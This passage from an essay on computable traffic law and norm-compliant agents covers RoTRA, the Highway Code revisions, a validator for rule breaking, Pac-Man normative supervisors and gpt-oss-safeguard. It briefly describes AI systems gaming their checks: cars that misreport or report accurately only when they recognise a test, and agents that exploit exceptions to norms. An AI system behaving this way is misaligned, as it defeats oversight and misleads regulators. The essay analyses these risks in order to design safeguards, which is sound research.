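A third car also requested advice about the state it expected to be in next, but it behaved the same as the car that follows all advice. Many of the Code's rules already refer to what a driver intends to do, so a car gets the advice about a red light while still approaching it.

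Collenette and colleagues would fail the morally bankrupt car in a driving test, but they say that, strictly speaking, it drives legally. This is doubtful because Rule 144 of the Code legally requires drivers to show reasonable consideration for others, and a car that turns in front of oncoming traffic has arguably broken this rule. RoTRA's sample answer for another situation includes "must" advice to be considerate and careful. The car has no program for being considerate, so it can't act on this advice, just as the marketplace buyer could not act on a duty to return packaging. Collenette and colleagues suggest that following the more specific "should" rules can partly stand in for consideration.

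The experiment shows that cars given the same advice can drive differently. It does not test how well a car recognises what is on a real road, or what happens when the rules change.

### Fog and the missing 100 metres

Under rule 226, drivers must use headlights when visibility is seriously reduced, which generally means that they can't see for more than 100 metres. They may also use fog lights, but must switch them off when visibility improves. In RoTRA this becomes two rules:

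- If the car believes that visibility is seriously reduced, it must turn on its headlights and should turn on its fog lights.
- If the car believes that visibility is clear, it must turn off its fog lights.

This version turns "may" into "should", so a car that follows all advice will use its fog lights whenever there is fog, although the Code leaves that choice to the driver. An engineer could fix this by adding a "may" label.

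The 100-metre figure is also missing from RoTRA. The car has to decide whether visibility is seriously reduced and report only its conclusion, so qualification takes place inside the car, which must therefore contain that part of the Code. If the government raised the guideline to 150 metres, RoTRA could stay the same, but every manufacturer would have to change its own software, which a separate norm reasoner is supposed to make unnecessary.

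The fix is for the car to report how far it can see and for the norm reasoner to have a counts-as rule under which visibility of 100 metres or less counts as seriously reduced in standard driving. The published RoTRA only checks whether a term is in a list, so it can't compare a distance with a threshold. Prolog can compare numbers, so adding this check should be a small extension.

| Change to rule 226 | If the car reports "seriously reduced" | If the car reports a distance |
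|---|---|---|
| The guideline becomes 150 metres | Every manufacturer edits its software | An engineer edits one number in the norm reasoner |
| The guideline depends on the car's speed | Every manufacturer edits its software | An engineer edits one rule, and the car must also report its speed |
| Fog lights become compulsory in fog | An engineer edits one label in the norm reasoner | An engineer edits one label in the norm reasoner |

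The word "generally" makes the 100-metre rule defeasible, and its exceptions may depend on facts other than distance. The guideline is also written for human eyesight. Radar can detect a lorry through fog that would hide it from a driver. If the car reported its radar's range as the visibility, the norm reasoner would conclude that visibility was good, and the car might drive without the headlights that other people need to see it. The shared vocabulary therefore has to define visibility as the distance a person could see, and the car has to estimate that distance.

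RoTRA also treats any belief the car does not report as false. If the part of the car that judges visibility fails and reports nothing, RoTRA gives no advice about fog and no error message. The paper by Collenette and colleagues contains an accidental example, in which the car's sample query reports "visibility_clear" but the printed rule requires "visibilityClear". Prolog treats these as different terms, so the printed rule would not produce the advice to turn off the fog lights, although the paper's sample answer includes it. The mismatch may only be a misprint, but in a real car it would disable a legal rule without anyone noticing. A safer interface would require the car to answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" to each question on a fixed list, and would raise an alarm if an answer was missing.

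### The revision of January 2022

Collenette and colleagues used the Code as it stood in September 2021. The government revised it four months later, adding or updating 50 rules according to its summary, *The Highway Code: 8 changes you need to know from 29 January 2022*. The revision is a good test of what changes RoTRA and a car that used it would have needed.

One of the main changes concerns pedestrians at junctions. Under the old Rule 170, drivers turning into a road were to watch out for pedestrians crossing it. Under the new text, in the Department for Transport's *The Highway Code* (2021), drivers turning into or out of a road should give way to pedestrians crossing or waiting to cross it.

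RoTRA needs only one more rule to cover people who are waiting: if a pedestrian is waiting to cross and the car intends to turn, the car should give way. Following that rule requires much more of the car, which has to detect people standing still beside the road, work out which of them are waiting to cross, and identify which road they want to cross. A car designed for the old rule might have paid little attention to people on the pavement until they stepped off the kerb.

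If the manufacturer doesn't add this ability, the car never reports a waiting pedestrian, so the new rule never applies and the car keeps turning in front of people. An inspector who checked only whether the car followed RoTRA's advice would find nothing wrong, because RoTRA would not have given any advice about the waiting pedestrians.

Other parts of the revision also require new facts.

| New or changed rule | Change in the norm reasoner | What the car must perceive or calculate |
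|---|---|---|
| Give way to people waiting at a zebra crossing | One new rule | Whether a person at the kerb intends to cross |
| Give way at a parallel crossing, which has a cycle route beside the zebra stripes | A "must" for people on the crossing and a "should" for those waiting | The type of crossing, and cyclists as well as pedestrians |
| Leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph, and more at higher speeds | A rule that compares distances and speeds | The gap it will leave and its own speed |
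| Pass a horse rider at under 10 mph and leave at least 2 metres | A rule that compares distances and speeds | That the road user is on a horse, as well as the gap and the speed |
| Let cyclists on a roundabout move across the car's path | One new rule | Where each cyclist is heading |

The passing distances are probably the easiest of these for a car, which has to measure gaps and speeds anyway. But the Code gives no figure for overtaking a cyclist at more than 30 mph, so someone has to choose one.

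The revision also matters for autonomous cars where it imposes no duty on drivers. For example, it advises cyclists to ride in the centre of their lane on quiet roads, so a program that predicts where cyclists will be may need to change. For the same reason, Boer and van Engers keep the law separate from expectations about how people behave.

Many amendments are smaller. The government's *Updates* page lists nine sets of amendments from 2021 to October 2025. Those of September 2023, for instance, reflected a cut in the speed limit in built-up areas of Wales from 30 to 20 mph. An engineer could change this number in the norm reasoner without changing the car, if the car already reported its speed, its location and the type of road. A car that reported only whether it was within the speed limit would need new software.

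The alternative is to write the rules into the car. Alves, Dennis and Fisher do this with the old version of rule 170 in *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle*. Their agent watches for road users until nobody is crossing and there is a safe gap, and then it may enter the junction. They write the rule in temporal logic, which can express "until" and "eventually", and then translate each condition into the beliefs and plans of a BDI agent. To cover waiting pedestrians, a programmer would have to change the formula, translate it again and install new plans. With RoTRA, the plans could stay the same if the car already had one for giving way. Either way, the car would also need to be able to recognise a waiting pedestrian, which is probably the larger job.

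### Open texture on the road

Suppose a woman stands at the kerb of a side road, typing a message on her phone, and means to cross when she has finished. Even if the car had all this information, it might not be clear whether she is "waiting to cross" in the sense of rule 170.

H. L. A. Hart illustrated open texture with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly bans an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it also bans bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Examining the roller skates more closely won't help, because the doubt is about the word "vehicle". Someone has to decide whether the word covers them, perhaps by considering what the ban is for. Uncertain evidence is a different problem. If a parked van hides the kerb, a camera in a better position can show whether anyone is standing there.

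Traffic produces many cases like Hart's. One researcher told Tennant, Neels and colleagues (*Code, Culture, and Concrete*, 2021) that the driver's handbook contains nothing about people crossing the street on a skateboard. The sentence in the British Code that includes people in wheelchairs and on mobility scooters among pedestrians does not mention skateboards. Commenting on a government blog post about the revision, *Changes to The Highway Code* (2022), a reader asked whether traffic leaving a fast, busy roundabout should now stop for a pedestrian waiting to cross.

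McLachlan, Neil and colleagues explain in *Smart automotive technology adherence to the law* why the law for drivers is so vague. Manufacturers must follow detailed technical rules, such as those for brakes, that are fairly easy to turn into a program, but drivers must use "due care and attention", a phrase that can cover situations nobody foresaw. Some rules for drivers are also unclear when applied to a machine. For example, Rule 161 requires drivers to use all their mirrors effectively, but a car with sensors on every side may not need mirrors.

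McLachlan and colleagues doubt that a car should reason about the law while it drives, partly because this would take too much computing time. They would rather use formal versions of the law to advise engineers during the car's design. RoTRA's speed is a good answer to the concern about computing time, at least for rules as simple as its own, but it doesn't solve the problem of vague legal terms.

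Henry Prakken's 2017 study of Dutch traffic law considers three ways to make autonomous cars comply with it. As Collenette and colleagues summarise them, a designer can guarantee compliance, model the traffic and its rules, or train the car to comply. Prakken wants research to focus on "safe and anticipatory" driving rather than rare moral dilemmas. Training might be the best way to teach a car to anticipate what a person at the kerb will do, since nobody can list all the cues. But if the trained system also decides what counts as "waiting to cross", no written rule will show which cases it includes.

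Hanif Bhuiyan and colleagues (2020) tried to make a vague term computable by writing the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, in defeasible deontic logic, a formal language for obligations and permissions that have exceptions. Their program applied these rules to a structured description of the surroundings to determine whether it was safe to overtake. According to Collenette and colleagues, Bhuiyan's team simulated a number of overtaking scenarios and asked experts to interpret them. Expert judgement is a sensible standard when the law offers no exact one, but agreement with these experts on these scenarios doesn't show how a court would judge a manoeuvre that none of them had considered.

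Having the norm reasoner judge what is safe still has the advantage that lawyers can read one definition of a safe gap and change it after a court ruling. In Alves and colleagues' design, "safe gap" is a single symbol that also covers any other situation at a junction in which the car must take extra care. If each manufacturer decides when its cars use this symbol, each may define a safe gap differently. If cars report speeds and distances instead, the norm reasoner can apply one definition, but a ruling may depend on something that cars don't report, such as ice on the road or the age of a pedestrian.

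More detailed rules also have a drawback. Tennant and colleagues warn that self-driving cars may make flexible rules rigid, because programmers want exact instructions. An exact passing distance, for example, would be easier to enforce but would leave drivers and cyclists less room for judgement. Tennant and colleagues want a democratic debate about such choices.

### The careful and competent driver

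The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also sets an open-textured standard. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, under which self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The legal benchmark for human drivers is the same "careful and competent" standard, according to *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, a government research page.

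The government published a draft of the principles on 17 June 2026 in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). It will use the final version to decide whether a self-driving vehicle may go on public roads. The draft has ten principles, and the consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Two days after the consultation opened, Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted that the government had not yet listed any vehicle as automated under an earlier act from 2018.

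The government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* lists obeying traffic rules as only one of the draft's five themes. The others are control of the vehicle, response to hazards, interaction with other road users and adaptation to road conditions. A car could therefore follow all of RoTRA's advice and still not be safe enough. If the government later made the principles stricter, engineers might have to change how the car drives even if the Code's rules stayed the same.

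### What an investigator can learn from the record

Collenette and colleagues argue that RoTRA would let outsiders hold cars to account without seeing the manufacturer's source code. The car records the facts it reported and the advice it received. If a car drives through thick fog without headlights and hits a cyclist, for example, an investigator can compare this record with what the car did.

| What the record contains | What probably went wrong |
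|---|---|
| The car reported that visibility was clear | The car's observation or its qualification |
| The car reported seriously reduced visibility but got no advice to use headlights | The rule in RoTRA |
| The car reported seriously reduced visibility, got the advice and left its headlights off | The car's decision, or the headlights themselves |
| The car reported nothing about visibility | A sensor, a mismatch of terms, or a fact that the manufacturer never programmed the car to report |

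This is an advantage over a car whose neural network turns camera images straight into steering and braking. But the record alone does not show that there was fog, so the investigator needs a witness, a weather report or another camera to establish that the car's report was wrong.

The record would be more useful if the car reported how far it could see. If it reported 300 metres in thick fog, its observation was wrong. If it reported 80 metres and RoTRA did not classify this as seriously reduced visibility, the counts-as rule was wrong. When the car reports only whether visibility is seriously reduced, the investigator can't distinguish these errors without looking inside the car.

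The argument also depends on truthful reports, which Collenette and colleagues assume. They acknowledge the problem, citing the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently during tests. A dishonest manufacturer could have its cars report clear visibility whenever headlights would be inconvenient. It could also have them leave out some beliefs, which would be harder to prove because RoTRA accepts incomplete reports and an omission could be an honest mistake.

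A car's reports can also be misleading about the basis for its decisions without any dishonesty. One part of its software might write the reports while another part, perhaps a neural network, does the driving. The car could then brake for a pedestrian it never reported, or report a pedestrian that had no influence on its driving.

Regulators could test a car in scenes where they already know the facts and check its reports against them. Collenette and colleagues propose a similar "virtual driving test", although it would not catch a car that recognised the test and reported accurately only then. They also suggest using verification software to prove that a car's decision-making program never ignores a "must". This proof would cover how the car responds to advice, but not whether it reported the right facts. Collenette and colleagues accept that RoTRA moves the question of trust from the car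 to the tool and the certification process.

### Readable rules and a separate validator

In *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Sartor and Wyner write the Code's junction rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program translates into Prolog. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa argue in an earlier paper on the same subject, *Mind the Gaps* (2025), that human drivers and automated vehicles should share one accessible model of the rules.

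Their version of rule 170 includes the 2022 revision. Under it, a vehicle at a junction should give way to a pedestrian who is crossing or waiting to cross. Adding waiting pedestrians to such a rule takes one line, and a lawyer can check it without knowing Prolog. A lawyer might also notice that the rule as printed lacks the Code's condition that the driver is turning, so it also applies to a vehicle going straight ahead. Readable rules do not help with perception, however. As in RoTRA, the car has to supply "waiting to cross" as a fact.

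Sartor and Wyner assume that the sensors' output is trustworthy, but they don't rely on the car alone to report what it did. Roadside cameras detect speeding and red-light violations. A separate program, the *validator*, gets the violation from the camera and the circumstances from the car, including a trace of the car's reasoning. Like a police officer or judge, the validator then decides whether the car deserves a penalty.

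Sartor and Wyner include the validator because drivers sometimes have good reasons to break a rule, for example by moving past a red light to make room for an ambulance. In their design, a car can have a "justification", such as taking a patient to hospital. The printed rule accepts any justification as an exception to the duty to stop at a stop sign, so being in a hurry would be enough. They describe this part as work in progress. The validator will need its own rules about which justifications are good.

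The car also has a stock of points and can break a rule only if it has enough of them to pay the penalty. After each penalty, its willingness to break rules falls from *b* to

*b* × (1 − penalty / points).

A car with 12 points that incurs a penalty of 3 becomes a quarter less willing to break rules. Like the passenger who compares the price of a ticket with the expected fine, the car weighs the penalty against the benefit of breaking the rule. As a safeguard, it follows the rules that would prevent a collision if it sees another road user it might hit. But if it fails to see a pedestrian, it may miss its duty to give way and also take more risks, because the same error disables the safeguard.

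Sartor and Wyner have connected their rules to driving simulators but leave measurements for later. Their cameras would make some violations harder to hide. A car could not deny crossing a red light, for example, though it could still falsely report an ambulance unless the camera also recorded the rest of the junction. A car that turned in front of a waiting pedestrian would not trigger a speed or red-light camera, so the case would never reach the validator.

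## Ethical Pac-Man: a rule checker for a learning agent

Alice and the marketplace buyer choose among plans that a programmer wrote, so someone can read the plans and find where a legal rule matters. An agent trained by *reinforcement learning* has no such plans. It learns by trial and error, and the result is a collection of numbers that nobody can read as rules. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) connects a norm reasoner, called a *normative supervisor*, to an agent of this kind that plays the arcade game Pac-Man.

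The norms are invented ethical rules, such as a ban on Pac-Man eating ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues hold that ethical and legal norms differ only in how they arise, not in what follows from them. Invented norms also make updates easier to study, because researchers can change them at will and count the results over 1,000 games.

### How the agent learns

Pac-Man moves through a maze of 20 by 11 cells that contains 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, which wander at random. It gains 10 points for each food pellet and loses 1 point at every step. It wins the game and gains 500 points if it eats all the food pellets, but loses the game and 500 points if it runs into a ghost. Two "power pellets" make the ghosts scared, and Pac-Man can eat a scared ghost for 200 points.

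The program keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then plays as well as it can. After every move during training, it corrects the estimate:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

Here *r* is the reward for the move, *s*′ is the new state, α sets the size of the correction and γ gives later rewards less weight. Suppose the estimate for moving east is 20. Pac-Man moves east, gains 9 points (a pellet minus the cost of the step) and reaches a cell where the best next move has an estimate of 30. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the move now looks worth 9 + 0.9 × 30 = 36, so the estimate rises halfway from 20 to 36, to 28. After training, the agent's *policy* is to take the action with the highest estimate in each state. The maze has too many states to store an estimate for each, so the program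 calculates estimates from a few features, such as the distance to a ghost, and learns how much weight to give each feature.

### From benevolence to a forbidden move

Neufeld and colleagues add a supervisor to a Pac-Man agent that has already learned to play. Before each move, the agent sends the supervisor the current state and the possible actions. The supervisor removes the actions that break a norm, and the agent's policy picks the best of the rest. Unlike Alice, who only receives a report that an act is prohibited, Pac-Man cannot choose to break a rule if it has a lawful alternative. A designer could instead subtract points whenever Pac-Man eats a ghost and let it learn not to eat them, but Neufeld and colleagues object that even a small change to the norms would then mean training the agent again from scratch.

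The supervisor finds the forbidden actions with a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, the language in which Bhuiyan's team wrote Queensland's overtaking rules. Besides defeasible rules, the logic has strict rules, which allow no exceptions, and defeaters. A defeater can block a defeasible rule but can't prove anything, so it can express a permission. Engineers can also rank the rules, which would let RoTRA put a police officer's signal above a red light. The prover can prove an obligation only if a rule supports it and every rule for the opposite either doesn't apply or is overridden by a stronger rule.

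Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the longest chain of counts-as rules for the game. The only obligation is that Pac-Man must be benevolent. Three constitutive rules connect this to the maze:

1. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent.
2. Eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person.
3. Moving into the same cell as a scared blue ghost counts as eating it.

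The supervisor has to follow this chain backwards, since it must judge a move before Pac-Man makes it. If *X* counts as *Y* and *Y* is prohibited, then *X* is prohibited too. The ban on not being benevolent becomes a ban on eating a person, then on eating a blue ghost, and finally on a particular move. In the notation of the 2021 paper, slightly simplified, the last step for a ghost to the north is

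scared(ghost), inNorthRange(ghost), **O**(¬eat(ghost)) ⇒ **O**(¬North),

where **O** means "it is obligatory that" and ¬ means "not".

Pac-Man does not know where a ghost will go next, so the rules count a ghost as in range to the north if it is in the cell north of Pac-Man or could enter that cell in one step. Suppose Pac-Man is at (2, 3) in an open part of the maze, with a scared blue ghost at (2, 5) and a scared orange ghost at (4, 3). Pac-Man might meet the blue ghost if it goes north to (2, 4), or the orange one if it goes east to (3, 3).

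| Rules about ghosts | Moves the supervisor leaves open |
|---|---|
| Eating either ghost counts as eating a person | South, West, Stop |
| Only eating the blue ghost does | South, West, Stop, East |
| Eating either does, but Pac-Man may eat the blue ghost | South, West, Stop, North |
| Eating neither does | All five |

An engineer can move from one row to another by adding or deleting one or two rules, without changing any of the numbers the agent has learned. The next time Pac-Man is in this position, it has different moves to choose from.

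An engineer who wants to let Pac-Man eat blue ghosts can either delete the rule that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person or add a permission to eat blue ghosts. As with the farmer's riverside fields, the choice matters if another norm mentions eating a person.

Adding one norm can require changes to several rules, even though the learned policy stays the same. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) added the norm that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. This is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, one that arises when somebody breaks another norm. The backward rules only pass on prohibitions, so the engineers also had to write counts-as rules in the other direction, from a move to eating, and rank them above the original ban. In a position where Pac-Man could not avoid the risk of eating a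 ghost, the supervisor then recommended only stopping, because going east or west would have broken two norms instead of one.

### Results over 1,000 games

In the first tests, of 100 games each, an agent that had learned to hunt scared ghosts ate none under the supervisor. Neufeld and colleagues then trained agents on 250 games and tested them on 1,000.

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) repeated the experiment with the same numbers of training and test games, but replaced the theorem prover with *answer-set programming*, in which a solver looks for sets of statements that satisfy all the strict rules. Obligations are "weak constraints", each with a level of importance. If some must be broken, the solver chooses a solution that breaks the least important ones.

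| Norms | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Eat no ghosts | Theorem prover | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Eat no ghosts | Answer sets | 91.2% | 1,217 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | Theorem prover | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | Answer sets | 90.6% | 1,366 | 0.001 | 0.788 |

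Pac-Man won about as often with the norms as without them. Its score fell mainly because it gave up the points for eating ghosts, which can total 800 in a game. Under the ban on eating any ghosts, it ate 43 in 1,000 games with the theorem prover and 31 with answer sets, a difference small enough to be chance. The answer-set version was faster, with an average running time of 6.7 seconds against 10.1.

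The lower winning rate that Hatschka and colleagues report under the ban on blue ghosts comes from comparing their 1,000 games with the original supervisor's early test of 100 games, in which it won 94%. The original won 89.3% in its longer test, so there is no drop to explain by suggesting, as they do, that their Pac-Man would rather lose than eat a ghost.

The method is more useful when norms conflict. In one variant, protecting the blue ghost has the highest priority, Pac-Man may eat orange ghosts once it has eaten any ghost, and it must stop for one move after eating one. Under these norms, Pac-Man ate 2 blue and 43 orange ghosts in 1,000 games. That is more ghosts in total than under the plain ban but far fewer blue ones, consistent with the priority on protecting them.

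The program that Hatschka and colleagues ran, however, directly forbids moves towards scared ghosts and has no separate category for "eating a ghost". Their written rules keep that category to make them easier to read. To change what counts as eating, an engineer would have to edit the program's rules for individual moves. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that even simple obligations can need many constraints, and they would like other software to work out which actions fulfil an obligation.

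### Why Pac-Man still eats ghosts

Most violations happened when Pac-Man was in a corridor with a scared ghost on each side. No move was permitted, because he could eat a ghost by moving either way, or by standing still if a ghost walked into him. In that situation, the supervisor scores each move by the number of rules it follows minus the number it breaks. The policy, which has learned that eating a ghost earns 200 points, then chooses among the highest-scoring moves.

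A ghost can also trap Pac-Man in a dead end, which happened once in about 2,000 games. Neufeld and colleagues prove that in this maze these are the only two situations in which the ban on eating ghosts leaves Pac-Man no permitted move.

In a third case, Pac-Man eats a ghost without breaking a rule. Pac-Man and a ghost enter a power pellet's cell at the same moment. The ghost is not scared before the move, so no rule forbids the move. The game then makes the ghost scared before working out who eats whom. The supervisor judged the move on correct facts, but those facts changed before the move was complete. An auditor who looked only for rule violations would miss the eaten ghost.

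Whenever no permitted move exists, the supervisor saves a report that includes the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues used the early reports to find four dangerous places in the maze. They then added a norm against entering "danger", with counts-as rules that define which moves count as entering it when a ghost is near. In the next 100 games, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts. In the longer tests, it ate none even without this norm, perhaps because a better-trained agent had less reason to visit those places.

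### A policy that doesn't know the rules

Separation can make the agent worse at the game, as the same "danger" norm shows. Ghosts become scared only when Pac-Man eats a power pellet, so Neufeld and colleagues declared the cells with power pellets dangerous to keep him from eating scared ghosts. He ate no ghosts in 1,000 games, but won only 13.9% of them, even though it is possible to win without eating any power pellets.

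The engineers had changed the norm without retraining the agent, which obeyed the new norm but could no longer do its job. It had learned to value the cells that were now off limits. When it walked up to a power pellet, the supervisor blocked the next step, and the policy selected its second choice, which was sometimes to stop. The same thing happened at the next move, so Pac-Man could stand beside the pellet until a ghost caught it. The ban also created four more places where ghosts could trap it.

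Norms can influence learning even when a separate program applies them. In another variant, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but once it has eaten one it may eat as many as it likes. It broke the ban in 55 of 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts in total. Neufeld and colleagues explain that the extra rewards after a first violation affected what the agent learned, so it ended up more often in positions where it could not avoid eating a ghost. This implies that the agent was still learning while the supervisor filtered its moves. A cleaner test of updating the norms would be to train one policy, freeze it and run it under each set.

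### Training on the verdicts

Neufeld's 2022 method also uses the supervisor as a teacher. During training, the agent may take any action, and the supervisor checks whether the norms forbid it. If they do, the agent receives a penalty:

*R*(*s*, *a*) = −1 if the prover can show that *a* is forbidden in *s*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent learns two sets of estimates, one for the game's points and one for these penalties. One version adds them, with a weight on the penalties. Another keeps only the actions with the best penalty estimate, then chooses the one with the highest points estimate. The size of the penalty does not affect which policies comply best, since doubling every penalty doubles every policy's total and leaves their order unchanged.

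The first tests used a small maze of 5 by 3 cells with one ghost, 9,000 training games and 1,000 test games. Both versions of the method gave the same results.

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on points only | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Trained on points only, with supervisor | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Trained on points and verdicts | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
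| Trained on points and verdicts, with supervisor | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

In this maze, Pac-Man did best with both filtering and training on the verdicts. Filtering alone stopped the violations, but Pac-Man won many fewer games. Training alone cut the number of ghosts eaten to a sixth and raised the number of wins, but Pac-Man still ate a ghost in about one game in seven.

Training on the verdicts lets the agent plan ahead. Neufeld compares a car that turns back when it reaches a private road with one that chooses a lawful route from the start. An agent that has learned the penalties can leave a corridor before two ghosts close in, whereas the supervisor checks only the next move.

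In exchange, compliance becomes part of what the agent has learned, as it does in models trained on written policies. When Neufeld gave Pac-Man permission to eat the ghost in the small maze, the agents needed new training under the changed norms before they played exactly like the agent that had learned from points alone.

In the large maze, retraining alone was not enough. The new permission covered blue ghosts but not orange ones. The agent trained on points alone, with the supervisor, ate 0.83 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones. The agent trained on the verdicts still avoided both colours. One of the features it learned from was the number of ghosts within one step, whatever their colour, so it could not learn a rule that treated them differently. Neufeld replaced this feature with two, one for each colour, and trained the agent again. It then ate 0.81 blue ghosts per game, but also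 20 orange ones in 1,000 games. Changing one norm therefore required both new training and a change to what the agent could perceive, as with the Highway Code's rule about people waiting to cross.

| Change to the norms | Supervisor only | Training on verdicts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new ban | Takes effect at once, but the agent may get stuck | Needs new training | Takes effect at once, but the agent may get stuck |
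| A new permission | Takes effect at once | Needs new training | The agent may go on avoiding the act until it has new training |

The last column is an inference from how the two parts work. The supervisor can block an agent's moves, but it cannot undo training that has taught the agent to avoid a move. An organisation that combined the two could therefore enforce stricter laws immediately, but its agents might take longer to use the freedom allowed by looser ones.

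Training on verdicts has two further drawbacks. In the large maze, the version that puts compliance strictly first learned to stay at its starting point, where it could not break any rule. The penalties do not distinguish well between better and worse violations. Suppose Pac-Man must go north and, if it doesn't, must at least stop. It gets the same penalty for stopping as for going south. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) uses a different training method, which also penalises violations, to handle contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and obligations that depend on time.

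### Stakeholders, exceptions and a simulated taxi

Neufeld's training method assumes that someone has already written down all the norms and their exceptions. In his 2026 doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Benoît Alcaraz builds on that method but lets several parties argue about whether a norm applies. He tests his design, π-NoCCHIO, on a simulated taxi that has to do its job while following norms.

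In the method that Alcaraz builds on, each state of the world has labels, such as "on the road". Counts-as rules turn these labels into institutional facts before the program checks for violations. In one of his examples, taking an item from a shop without paying counts as stealing unless the person is the shop's manager.

Programs called avatars then represent parties such as the user, the manufacturer and the police, and put forward arguments, some of which attack others. Suppose a norm forbids the taxi to speed. One avatar argues that the passenger needs to get to hospital, which defeats the norm. Another replies that the passenger works there and is just late. If no avatar answers this reply, it defeats the first argument and the ban applies again. The system turns the outcome into a number, from which the taxi learns.

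This allows for disagreement about exceptions, but someone still has to supply the arguments. Alcaraz therefore adds an algorithm called ARIA, which looks for exceptions in records of past behaviour once somebody has identified the norm. ARIA could help with unwritten customs, but it would be less useful for an exception that a parliament enacted last week, because there would be no behaviour to learn it from. The taxi also still needs more training when a norm changes, because it learns from the verdicts.

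Alcaraz also describes *norm avoidance*, in which an agent exploits the norms, for instance by creating a situation in which one no longer applies. A taxi that is allowed to speed with a sick passenger on board might learn to look for sick passengers when it is running late. Pac-Man's unlimited permission after a first violation created a similar incentive. Alcaraz proposes ways to reduce such behaviour and tests them in small artificial environments. He thinks fixing the wording of each exception would not be enough, because designers often overlook conceptual flaws.

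### From game states to legal facts

In all the Pac-Man experiments, a person wrote the program that turns the state of the game into logical facts. It takes Pac-Man's position, the ghosts' positions, whether each ghost is scared, and the available moves, and produces facts such as "Pac-Man is at (2, 3)" and the counts-as rules that matter for that position. Creating only those rules keeps the prover fast. The prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average, or 45.6 milliseconds when it had to choose between forbidden moves.

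The translator leaves out food pellets because no norm mentions them. If a new norm banned Pac-Man from eating pellets in one corner of the maze, an engineer would have to extend the translator as well as the norms. The learned policy could stay the same, since the agent already has the pellets' locations.

The game makes the rest of the translation unusually easy. Its code determines exactly when Pac-Man eats a ghost, so engineers who know the code can write counts-as rules with no open texture. The positions are also exact, whereas Neufeld and colleagues note that in more complex settings the supervisor's judgement would depend on how accurately the agent can estimate the relevant features of its surroundings.

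In place of the handwritten translator, a robot would need at least a perception program, probably a trained one, to label what the sensors detect, and a threshold for how certain a label must be before it is reported as a fact. In Neufeld's example, a car moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe, but a camera can only estimate that distance. If the law added a new category of road user, developers might also have to collect examples and retrain the perception program.

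The robot would also need to predict the consequences of its actions. In Pac-Man, a scared ghost is either close enough to eat after the next move or it isn't. Hatschka and colleagues contrast this with an instruction to see to it that a child stays dry. To fulfil it, a robot must do more than avoid pouring water on the child. It may have to keep the child indoors because rain is on the way, which it couldn't work out from a list of forbidden moves.

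## Language models that read the rules at run time

In the systems described so far, people wrote the rules in a formal language, and a person or a program turned each situation into facts that matched those rules. A *language model*, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, may make both jobs unnecessary. A developer can give it a case and the current rules in ordinary English, then ask for a verdict. When the rules change, the developer supplies the new text.

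### A policy as part of the input

In October 2025, OpenAI released two models for this purpose that anyone can download, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), each takes a written policy and a piece of content, such as a message or a whole chat, and returns a label and its written reasoning. A gaming forum could supply a policy on posts about cheating, and a review site one on fake reviews. The developer decides what to do with the label, so the model works as a norm reasoner rather than as the agent.

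An ordinary content classifier learns from thousands of examples labelled under a policy. It never receives the policy, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. OpenAI trained an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching experts' judgments about how a policy applies, and gpt-oss-safeguard uses the same approach. OpenAI says it can now update a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier, but gives no figures.

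A new rule may not require new code, because gpt-oss-safeguard already receives the whole post. If a forum bans offers to lose a match for money, the developer only has to add a sentence to the policy, whereas an engineer who banned pellets in one corner of Pac-Man's maze would have to extend the translator. But if a rule depends on something outside the post, such as the author's age, the developer must also supply that fact.

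The table shows results from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). The F1 score combines the share of the model's flags that were correct with the share of items it should have flagged that it did flag.

| Model | Correct under all policies at once | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
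| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking, a general model | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

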